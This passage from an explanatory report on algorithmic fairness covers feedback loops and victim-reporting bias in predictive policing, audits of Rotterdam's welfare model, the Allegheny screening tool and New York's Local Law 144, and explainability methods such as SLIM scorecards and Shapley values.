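red: p × λ(A) × (1 − p)

black: (1 − p) × λ(B) × p

Both contain p(1 − p), so the urn gains red and black balls in the ratio of the two crime rates, whatever the current split of patrols. In the example with equal crime and a 60 to 40 split, the rule keeps 40 per cent of the records from A and 60 per cent of those from B:

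| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Records kept, on average | 24 | 24 |
| Crimes found per patrol | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Dividing the records by the number of patrols, as in the last row, also restores equality without discarding data. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give extra weight to people their sample was less likely to include.

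A police force can filter its records before they enter a commercial product, so it doesn't need access to the product's model. In 300 simulated years using the Oakland data, PredPol's uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run. With filtered records, the forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. The filter should apply only to crimes that patrols discovered, because residents' reports are assumed not to depend on patrols.

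To use the correction, a police force must know which crimes its patrols discovered and how often they visited each area, but that information may not exist. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), which investigated PredPol's actual predictions, could not establish whether officers had spent time in the predicted areas.

The correction also assumes that each patrol finds crime at the true rate. If officers find 20 offences per 100 patrols in area A instead of 10 because they search more people there, dividing by patrols will make A look twice as criminal as B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered or reported crime does not track actual crime.

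### When victims report at different rates

PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said they relied on crimes reported by victims. These choices largely avoid the feedback loop in the urn model but leave label bias, because victims report crimes less often in some areas. Dividing crime counts by patrol levels cannot correct this bias, because patrols did not cause the difference in reporting.

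Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this problem in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents to estimate, for each of 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims of crime and the share of victims who had told the police. They generated six years of artificial crimes based on these rates, deleted the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts as hot spots.

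Usaquén, where victims reported least, got only 20 per cent as many hot spots as it should have had, while Kennedy, where they reported more, got 126 per cent. The last column below shows the average amount of crime a cell needed before the model selected it. The units are crimes per day in a scaled-down city, so the figures are useful only for comparing districts.

| District | Residents who were victims in six months | Victims who reported | Crime needed for a hot spot |
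|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

The neglected areas included Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues found no simple relationship between a district's wealth and the model's errors.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong cells. In Usaquén, this correction multiplies every forecast by 7.7, so a cell where one victim happened to report a crime gets a much higher forecast than an equally dangerous cell where nobody did. Fixing this would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

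Even a perfect survey of crime reporting would miss a later stage, when police decide whether to record a complaint. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class ones. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method that looks for areas whose reporting profile differs from that of similar areas. Auditors can use it to decide where to investigate, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

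Police may also reject a corrected forecast. In an experiment reported in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) told senior Colombian officers how often residents of two invented neighbourhoods reported crime, and asked which neighbourhood had more of it. The officers chose correctly 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 per cent when they had to allow for reporting rates. Officers who ignored the rates often overrode an algorithm that had adjusted for them.

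### What happened when police used the forecasts

The main randomised evidence on racial disparity comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*. Officers received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which.

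The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's boxes and days when they used the analysts' boxes. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's boxes, but more crime happened in those boxes too. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third.

This is useful evidence that the software did not immediately make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It does not show that either method was fair. It is also weak evidence about feedback, because the trial switched methods from day to day and lasted less than eight months in each division. Any distortion that built up in the city's crime records could have affected both methods. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) reports that Brantingham and Mohler were founders of PredPol,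 which gave them a stake in the result.

The Los Angeles forecasts used reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, so the additional arrests did not feed directly into them. A system trained on arrests would have taken in twice as many arrests from the boxes it selected. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment in Pittsburgh where 20,000 hot-spot patrols produced four arrests, which would give an arrest-based feedback loop almost no data.

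Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the effects of police presence inside PredPol's boxes. In November 2019, a large US jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw before the change with similar ones that they no longer saw after it. Police presence prevented roughly three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes. It also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests connected with traffic incidents and in arrests for serious violence, the latter mainly because arrests of white people fell.

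The Los Angeles trial could not detect an effect common to boxes picked by software and boxes picked by analysts, so its findings are compatible with Jabri's. Sending police to a box may widen disparities under either method. Jabri's results also suggest that feedback can lower or raise later forecasts. Patrols that deter burglary leave fewer burglary records for the next forecast, while patrols that find more traffic offences would raise a forecast based on those offences.

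Place-based software has lost much of its early support. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz and Oakland later banned predictive policing. PredPol became Geolitica, and the police technology company SoundThinking effectively bought it in 2023. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* found that more rigorous evaluations of such software reported smaller benefits. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

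Going back to conventional methods does not remove the loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They found that ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high recorded crime, also produced feedback. Predictive policing was on average fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it could eventually become the less fair of the two. In some versions of the simulation, the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland.

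Some newer systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage summarised a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial records and other data. The units pass names to local police, who pull the drivers over without suspecting them of a specific crime. If the results of those stops inform later selections, the units will learn mostly about the kinds of drivers they already select.

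## Algorithm audits

People found most of the faults described so far by examining tools that agencies were already using or testing. ProPublica examined COMPAS, and Amsterdam examined its own welfare model. The findings of such an audit depend heavily on who the auditors are and how much of the system they can see, and the system's owner is often free to ignore the results.

### Types of audit

In an internal audit, employees of the organisation that builds or uses a tool examine it. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires an outside firm to do so. Journalists, academics and campaigners carry out independent audits, often without the organisation's help. Lawmakers sometimes use "independent" more loosely. New York City requires employers to hire an independent auditor for their automated hiring tools, as *Auditing Work* (2024) describes. These are commissioned audits under the definition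 above, because the employer hires the auditor.

An impact assessment is a forecast, usually made before launch, of whom a system will affect and how badly it could harm them. A validation study tests whether a score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. The hospital tool that predicted cost could have passed a validation study, because it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The National Institute of Justice's review of PATTERN was both a validation study and an audit, since it measured the tool's accuracy and compared its errors by race. A certificate states that a system met some standard when someone checked it. It may be based on an audit, but a buyer who sees only the certificate cannot judge the evidence behind it.

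### An internal audit in five stages

Outside auditors can usually study only what a finished product does, often after it has already harmed people. Employees can inspect the training data and earlier versions of the model, and they can advise against a launch. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a procedure for internal audits that uses this access. Most of them worked at Google. One of their examples is an invented consultancy whose client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse:

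1. **Scoping.** The auditors read the project proposal, confirm which ethical principles the company has promised to follow, and write a social impact assessment. They note that a poor screening tool could lead to a child's death or the needless break-up of a family.
2. **Mapping.** They record who is building each part, interview the engineers and start a list of foreseeable failures with their effects, a technique from aerospace and other safety engineering. False positives would overwhelm staff and might separate families that could have recovered. False negatives might leave a child in danger.
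3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the project's documents. These include a datasheet, which explains how the training data came about, and a model card, which gives the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can have the engineers write it.
4. **Testing.** They run profiles of varied families through the model and check whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with risk. They then rank each possible failure by its likelihood and severity.
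5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers. They also file all the documents together so that others can later reconstruct the main decisions. For the screening tool, the company might decide to cancel the project.

Raji and colleagues treat the balance between false positives and false negatives as a question of values, which auditors should make explicit. They do not settle how close the results for different groups must be, although they suggest that the field could set tolerances as safety engineers do. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit can become a way to manage the employer's reputation. The consultancy in their example is invented, so the example does not show that a real company would cancel a paying project on its auditors' advice.

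### What outside auditors can measure

Outside auditors have to work with whatever the owner releases or a court or records law obliges it to release. This determines which measures they can use:

| What the auditors have | What they can measure |
|---|---|
| Scores and each person's group | The share of each group that the tool flags |
| Scores, groups and later outcomes | Error rates, predictive value and calibration for each group |
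| A working copy of the model | How a score changes when one input changes |
| The code and training data | Which inputs and label the model uses, and which groups have too few records |

Even auditors with complete records may have too few cases to detect a disparity. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20 per cent of people who did not have the outcome in a large group and 30 per cent in a small one, and the auditors have records on 50 such people from the small group. They would need to find at least 17 wrong flags among those 50 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A true rate of 30 per cent produces 15 on average and 17 or more only about one time in three, so about two audits in three would miss the disparity.

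The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and statisticians usually aim for 80 per cent. Here, auditors would need records on about 150 people without the outcome to reach that level, or about 300 people in total if half the group had the outcome. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many. When an audit finds no significant difference for a small group, the most likely explanation may be too little data.

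Auditors with a working copy of the model can partly avoid this problem by inventing as many test cases as they like. They can then see exactly how the model treats a 25-year-old, for example. But they still need real outcomes to find out whether it is wrong more often about 25-year-olds than about other people.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Officials could check their bank statements or visit them, and reportedly counted toothbrushes during visits. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

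Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the list of inputs and finally the model. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam gave this much access. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead, but the file containing the charts also included the individual records. The records did not show who had been found to have broken the rules.

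The reporters tested each input in two ways. First, they scored the people in the training data as they were and compared how often each group would be flagged. Second, to isolate the effect of a single input, they scored copies of the data that differed only in that input. For gender, they scored everyone once as a woman and once as a man.

The two tests produced very different results for parents. In the first, parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the highest-scoring tenth as in the data overall. In the second, the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, and the proportion above the threshold was only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the overrepresentation of parents therefore came from other inputs, such as the length of a past relationship, and deleting the question about children would have removed little of it. The pattern was reversed for gender.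 Women's average scores were 0.01 higher than men's in the first test and almost 0.02 higher in the second, so other differences between men and women partly offset the effect of the gender input. In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

Language had a larger effect. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when the inputs for Dutch were set to poor for everyone as when they were set to good. The reporters also combined inputs into profiles. A migrant mother's chance of being flagged was more than five times that of a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child, but a second set of artificial data mostly gave similar results.

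The training data had serious faults too. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of recipients the city picked at random. Some people in the data had been included because of anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. The label also treated honest mistakes and deliberate fraud alike.

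In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better than random selection at finding violations. If random checks find a violation in 21 per cent of cases, the model would find one in about 32 per cent, and about two out of three investigations would still have been needless. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing".

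Without data on outcomes, Lighthouse Reports could not calculate error rates or tell whether, for example, women broke the rules more often than men. The audit showed which people the model rated as suspicious and gave strong reasons to distrust the data behind those ratings, but it could not show how much of each gap between groups was due to error.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, independently of the audit, after changing the inputs four times and failing to remove the bias that its own assessments had found. The code contained a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It said it was designing a more transparent replacement but would not share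 the details.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Researchers who studied a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had the kind of records that the reporters in Rotterdam lacked. Hotline staff there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. It gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The tool therefore predicts a decision by the child welfare system, and that decision may itself be biased.

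In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of staff decisions and interviewed staff about how they used the scores. They calculated that if the tool had decided alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The actual gap was 9 points. Staff had narrowed it by looking at each case as a whole and allowing for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

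In an earlier, more favourable evaluation for the county in 2019, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found that the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case had narrowed after it adopted the tool. Both results can be true, because their evaluation compared the county before and after adoption, while Cheng and colleagues compared the tool alone with staff using it. Together the results suggest that the tool was tolerable as advice but would have been much worse as a substitute for staff. An audit of the scores alone would have overstated the disparity in actual investigations.

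In 2023, researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and HRDAG examined the tool's design instead. They objected that it used records from the criminal justice and mental health systems, and that families could not change some of the facts that raised their scores. The county kept the tool. Oregon had developed a similar tool and dropped it in June 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on the research in Allegheny County.

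### New York's duty to audit

Rotterdam and Allegheny County could decide how much to disclose. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have the tool audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify the people the tool assesses.

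The law's main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool advances 90 of 300 white applicants, 50 of 200 Black applicants and 20 of 100 Hispanic applicants. The selection rates are 30, 25 and 20 per cent, which gives impact ratios of 1, 0.83 and 0.67. The audit must report these figures by sex, by race and by combinations of the two.

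If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity, because employers rarely interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 14, and these are 10 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.4.

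Readers of the audits usually judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule, the 80 per cent threshold that Feldman and colleagues used for quantile repair. In the first example, only the result for Hispanic applicants falls below it. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that applies the rule, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet this or any other threshold.

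The rule also ignores sample size. If a tool selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, it fails with a ratio of 0.7, although a gap of three people could easily be due to chance. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, it passes with a ratio of 0.84, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. A tool that advances 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women has a selection ratio of 0.83, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

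### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for documents required by New York City's AI hiring law. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13. These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers their tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer can argue that its tool is exempt because recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. The study's title refers to this situation, in which the absence of an audit does not show whether the employer needed one.

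Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

An earlier analysis in *Null Compliance* found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are more consistent than they look because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 18 ratios, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, 52 per cent of audits would include at least one ratio below 0.8. A single low ratio in a long report is therefore weak evidence of discrimination unless the group is large or the result recurs.

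Missing data cast more doubt on the results. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate if all the unidentified applicants belonged to that group:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

For example, suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 per cent of men, so that the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 27 per cent and the ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women it selected, the rate would be 60 per cent and the ratio 1.2. On these extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent on the milder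 assumption that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

Auditors may also omit ratios for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which in an audit of 1,000 applicants means any group of fewer than 20 people. The exemption has a statistical rationale, because ratios based on so few people would be unreliable. But it often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results, and the law does not require anyone to collect more data on them.

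Some of the audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit based mostly or entirely on other companies' applicants. It also lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

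### Enforcement, and the position in 2026

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. That December, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the law's enforcement "ineffective".

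The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls were misdirected. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

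Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy for AI that emphasises using existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department had more money and staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

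Federal policy is moving in the opposite direction. The EEOC voted 2–1 in December to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Local Law 144 takes its categories from the form used to collect this data, and the effect on the city's audits is not yet clear. The commission also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines of this kind, issued in 1978. If the commission withdraws those, auditors could still calculate impact ratios, but the usual threshold would lose its official backing.

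### How much audits can achieve

The repair of the hospital algorithm remains the best argument for audits, because outsiders found the disparity and its cause, and the manufacturer acted on their findings. Amsterdam's tests of its own model also gave the city good reason to stop the pilot. In both cases, the auditors could compare the scores with outcomes, and someone with the power to change or stop the tool was willing to do so.

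Auditors may not agree on what to measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio that did. Most of these ratios arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Audit firms have said that this discretion lets less scrupulous competitors choose favourable data.

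Some auditors see this as a reason for better rules. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list problems with the New York law's metrics, data requirements and coverage of demographic groups, and offer their experience to other cities and states. They work for Eticas, which has built software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in more laws of this type. Raji and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to accept the results of a fixed and tested procedure, and cite surveys of tax audits. But every auditor in New York could follow a fixed procedure, calculate the same ratio correctly, and still miss a disparity among the few applicants who get interviews.

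Auditors are also paid by the companies whose tools they audit, so a firm that regularly fails its clients' tools may lose business. Three firms produced 56 per cent of the New York reports. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had recorded a failure. This may reflect leniency, but employers may also have dropped the tools that failed or kept those audits private. Payment alone does not make an audit worthless, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but financial auditors work under detailed rules and have much wider access to a company's records. Similarly, Raji and colleagues point out that internal audits have helped to control risk in aviation and medicine as one part of a larger system of checks.

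Independent auditors avoid the conflict of interest but often lack access. The reporters needed nearly two years to obtain the material they used from Rotterdam, even though it was the most open of the cities they contacted. Commissioned audit firms working under the New York law have also reported difficulty getting the data they need. Lawmakers could require owners to give outcomes and demographic records to qualified auditors under confidentiality rules. That would help where such records exist, but employers may not have them because some applicants never state their race.

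A company can publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. Publication may still put pressure on the company, since applicants, journalists or lawyers can act on the figure if they find it. Gerchick and colleagues know of no central collection of the city's audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers recommend a public archive and a ban on overwriting past audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it. Employers there cannot comply just by publishing evidence of discrimination.

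The New York audits are also narrow. They cover race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy, partly because of industry lobbying, and they examine each tool separately from the recruiters and other software used with it. They do not test whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, and so would one that rejected good candidates for bad reasons at the same rate in every group.

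Raji and colleagues answer part of this objection by having auditors consider, before any testing, whether a tool should exist at all, with advice from outside experts and marginalised groups. Auditors using this approach in Rotterdam could have asked why the city wanted to investigate people based on a score that was little better than chance. But their remit would still have been limited to the welfare algorithm, excluding the conditions that leave some residents poorer or more closely watched. Ugwudike proposes a "structural" audit that would include those conditions.

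## Explainability techniques

Audits compare a tool's results across groups, but a person with a high score usually wants to know why the score is high and whether it is right. An agency can answer by using a model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard of a few lines. If the model is too complex to read, the agency can run a second procedure that estimates how much each predictor contributed to the score. It can also disclose how the developers built the tool, including why they chose its label and threshold.

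The techniques called explanations provide different information. A readable model shows the actual calculation, while an explanation computed afterwards summarises a calculation that nobody can follow directly. Neither shows why the developers made their choices.

### Scorecards short enough to read

In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) tested whether courts must give up accuracy to get a model they can read. They used records of 33,796 people released from prisons in 15 US states in 1994 to predict whether police would arrest them within three years. The 48 yes-or-no predictors included whether the person had at least five prior arrests, but did not include race.

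Developers usually make a scorecard by fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its weights, which can cost accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' method, called SLIM, searches directly for the best card made of whole numbers. It minimises

share of people misclassified + C × number of predictors used + ε × total size of the points

C is the accuracy the developer will give up for each predictor left off the card. If C is 0.001, the card includes a predictor only if it lowers the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. ε is so small that it affects only the choice between cards that are otherwise equally good, such as a card and a copy with every number doubled. For these data, the researchers made C almost zero and instead limited each card to eight predictors, worth between −10 and 10 points each. They also varied how much weight the method gave to missed cases relative to false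 alarms.

One of the resulting cards predicts a new arrest for any offence if the total is above 1:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 on release | 2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 |
| Any prior arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over on release | −1 |

Among people whose records were not used in training, the card flagged 76.6 per cent of those who were rearrested and 44.5 per cent of those who were not.

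A reader can work out exactly whom the card flags. It flags people aged 18 to 24 with at least one prior arrest, people aged 25 to 39 with at least five, and people aged 40 or over with at least five, including one for a misdemeanour. A judge who thinks one arrest is too little to call a 24-year-old high risk can see that the card does so. Oddly, the card also flags a 19-year-old with two prior arrests but not a 17-year-old with the same record, although police rearrested 84 per cent of the prisoners released at 17 or younger. Very few prisoners were that young, so this gap hardly affected the card's accuracy.

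The researchers compared SLIM with eight other methods. The table gives the AUC for SLIM and for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees:

| Arrest predicted | SLIM | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drug offence | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
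| Murder or manslaughter | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

For the more common outcomes, the scorecards' AUCs were within 0.01 of the best opaque model's. The scorecards did clearly worse only on killings, for which police arrested 0.7 per cent of the group. Each AUC comes from 19 versions of a model, trained with different weights on the two kinds of error, so it describes a family of scorecards rather than the single card above. The data had almost nothing on education, employment or family. A complex model might gain more from such details than an eight-line card.

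An explainable boosting machine is a readable model that uses curves instead of fixed points. It gives each predictor its own curve and adds up the readings:

log-odds of the outcome = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, working on one predictor at a time. The curve for age might fall steeply until 25 and then level off, which a card with two age bands cannot show. Some versions add terms for pairs of predictors. Anyone with the curves can read off how much each fact contributed to a person's score. Amsterdam's welfare model was of this type, but its readable curves did not show which groups it would wrongly flag in the pilot.

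### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

When a model is too complex to interpret directly, developers often use Shapley values to explain its scores. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who contributed. In a risk model, each predictor's Shapley value is its share of the difference between a person's score and the average score.

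Suppose a model has two predictors and gives these risks for one defendant:

| Information used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None (the average for everyone) | 0.30 |
| Prior arrests only | 0.45 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.55 |

The two predictors together add 0.25 to the average, but how much each one adds depends on which comes first. If prior arrests come first, they add 0.15 and the neighbourhood then adds 0.10. If the neighbourhood comes first, it adds 0.06 and prior arrests then add 0.19. Each predictor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders, which is 0.17 for prior arrests and 0.08 for the neighbourhood.

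With more predictors, the calculation averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of a predictor = average over all orders of (prediction with it and those before it − prediction with only those before it)

Calculating exact Shapley values for ten predictors takes predictions for 1,024 combinations, and 48 predictors would take about 280 trillion, so software usually relies on samples or shortcuts. A trained model also requires a value for every predictor, so it cannot predict from prior arrests alone. The software typically fills in the missing values from other people's records and averages the resulting predictions. This can produce impossible profiles, such as a 19-year-old who has served 20 years in prison. Different ways of filling the gaps can also give the same defendant different Shapley values.

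Even an exact Shapley value describes only how the model arrived at the score. It doesn't show why the defendant has the prior arrests that contributed 0.17. If police patrol the neighbourhood heavily, some of those arrests may result from where the defendant lives, and the neighbourhood's real influence on the score is then larger than its Shapley value of 0.08. A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of removing a fact. Without the neighbourhood, this defendant's score would fall by 0.10 rather than 0.08.

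A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as one fewer arrest. LIME generates hypothetical people similar to the defendant, collects the opaque model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model to the results. An anchor is a set of facts about the defendant chosen so that nearly all similar hypothetical people who share them get the same decision.

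These methods seldom give someone grounds to overturn a decision, according to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose LIME shows a rejected loan applicant that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved the chance of approval. The researchers proved that even if the applicant is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, this shows at most that the model is wrong about someone with similar details. The model may still be right about the applicant. Most models are wrong about someone, so the bank has little reason to change its decision. The researchers consider one version of Shapley values even weaker evidence, because it relies heavily on predictions for people unlike the applicant.

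### Whether explanations help people notice bias

Judges and caseworkers usually make the final decision. Recent experiments offer little support for the common hope, stated in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), that explanations will help such users realise when a system recommends something for discriminatory reasons.

In *“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the test for US lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions with varying amounts of accurate but mostly irrelevant detail. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others. When they were wrong about a candidate, they were also more likely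 to have followed the model. Of the 28 people who saw the least detail, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender in their comments, more than in any other group. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

The explanations in this experiment omitted the information most useful for detecting bias, so the results do not show that a good explanation would fail. Most differences in how fair people rated the model were also not statistically significant. But the experiment shows that people may trust a discriminatory model more when given more information about it. Explanations can also be designed to make a model look fairer than it is.

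Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested explanations designed to reveal bias. They had 48 members of the public decide whether to grant parole to people in profiles based on the COMPAS data. The researchers had copied each criminal history across races and sexes, so no group had a worse record. Participants decided first alone, then with AI advice, then with both advice and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias, although some followed a different order. The study reports that the explanations significantly reduced most measures of bias compared with unaided decisions, and were marginally better than advice alone. Accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout.

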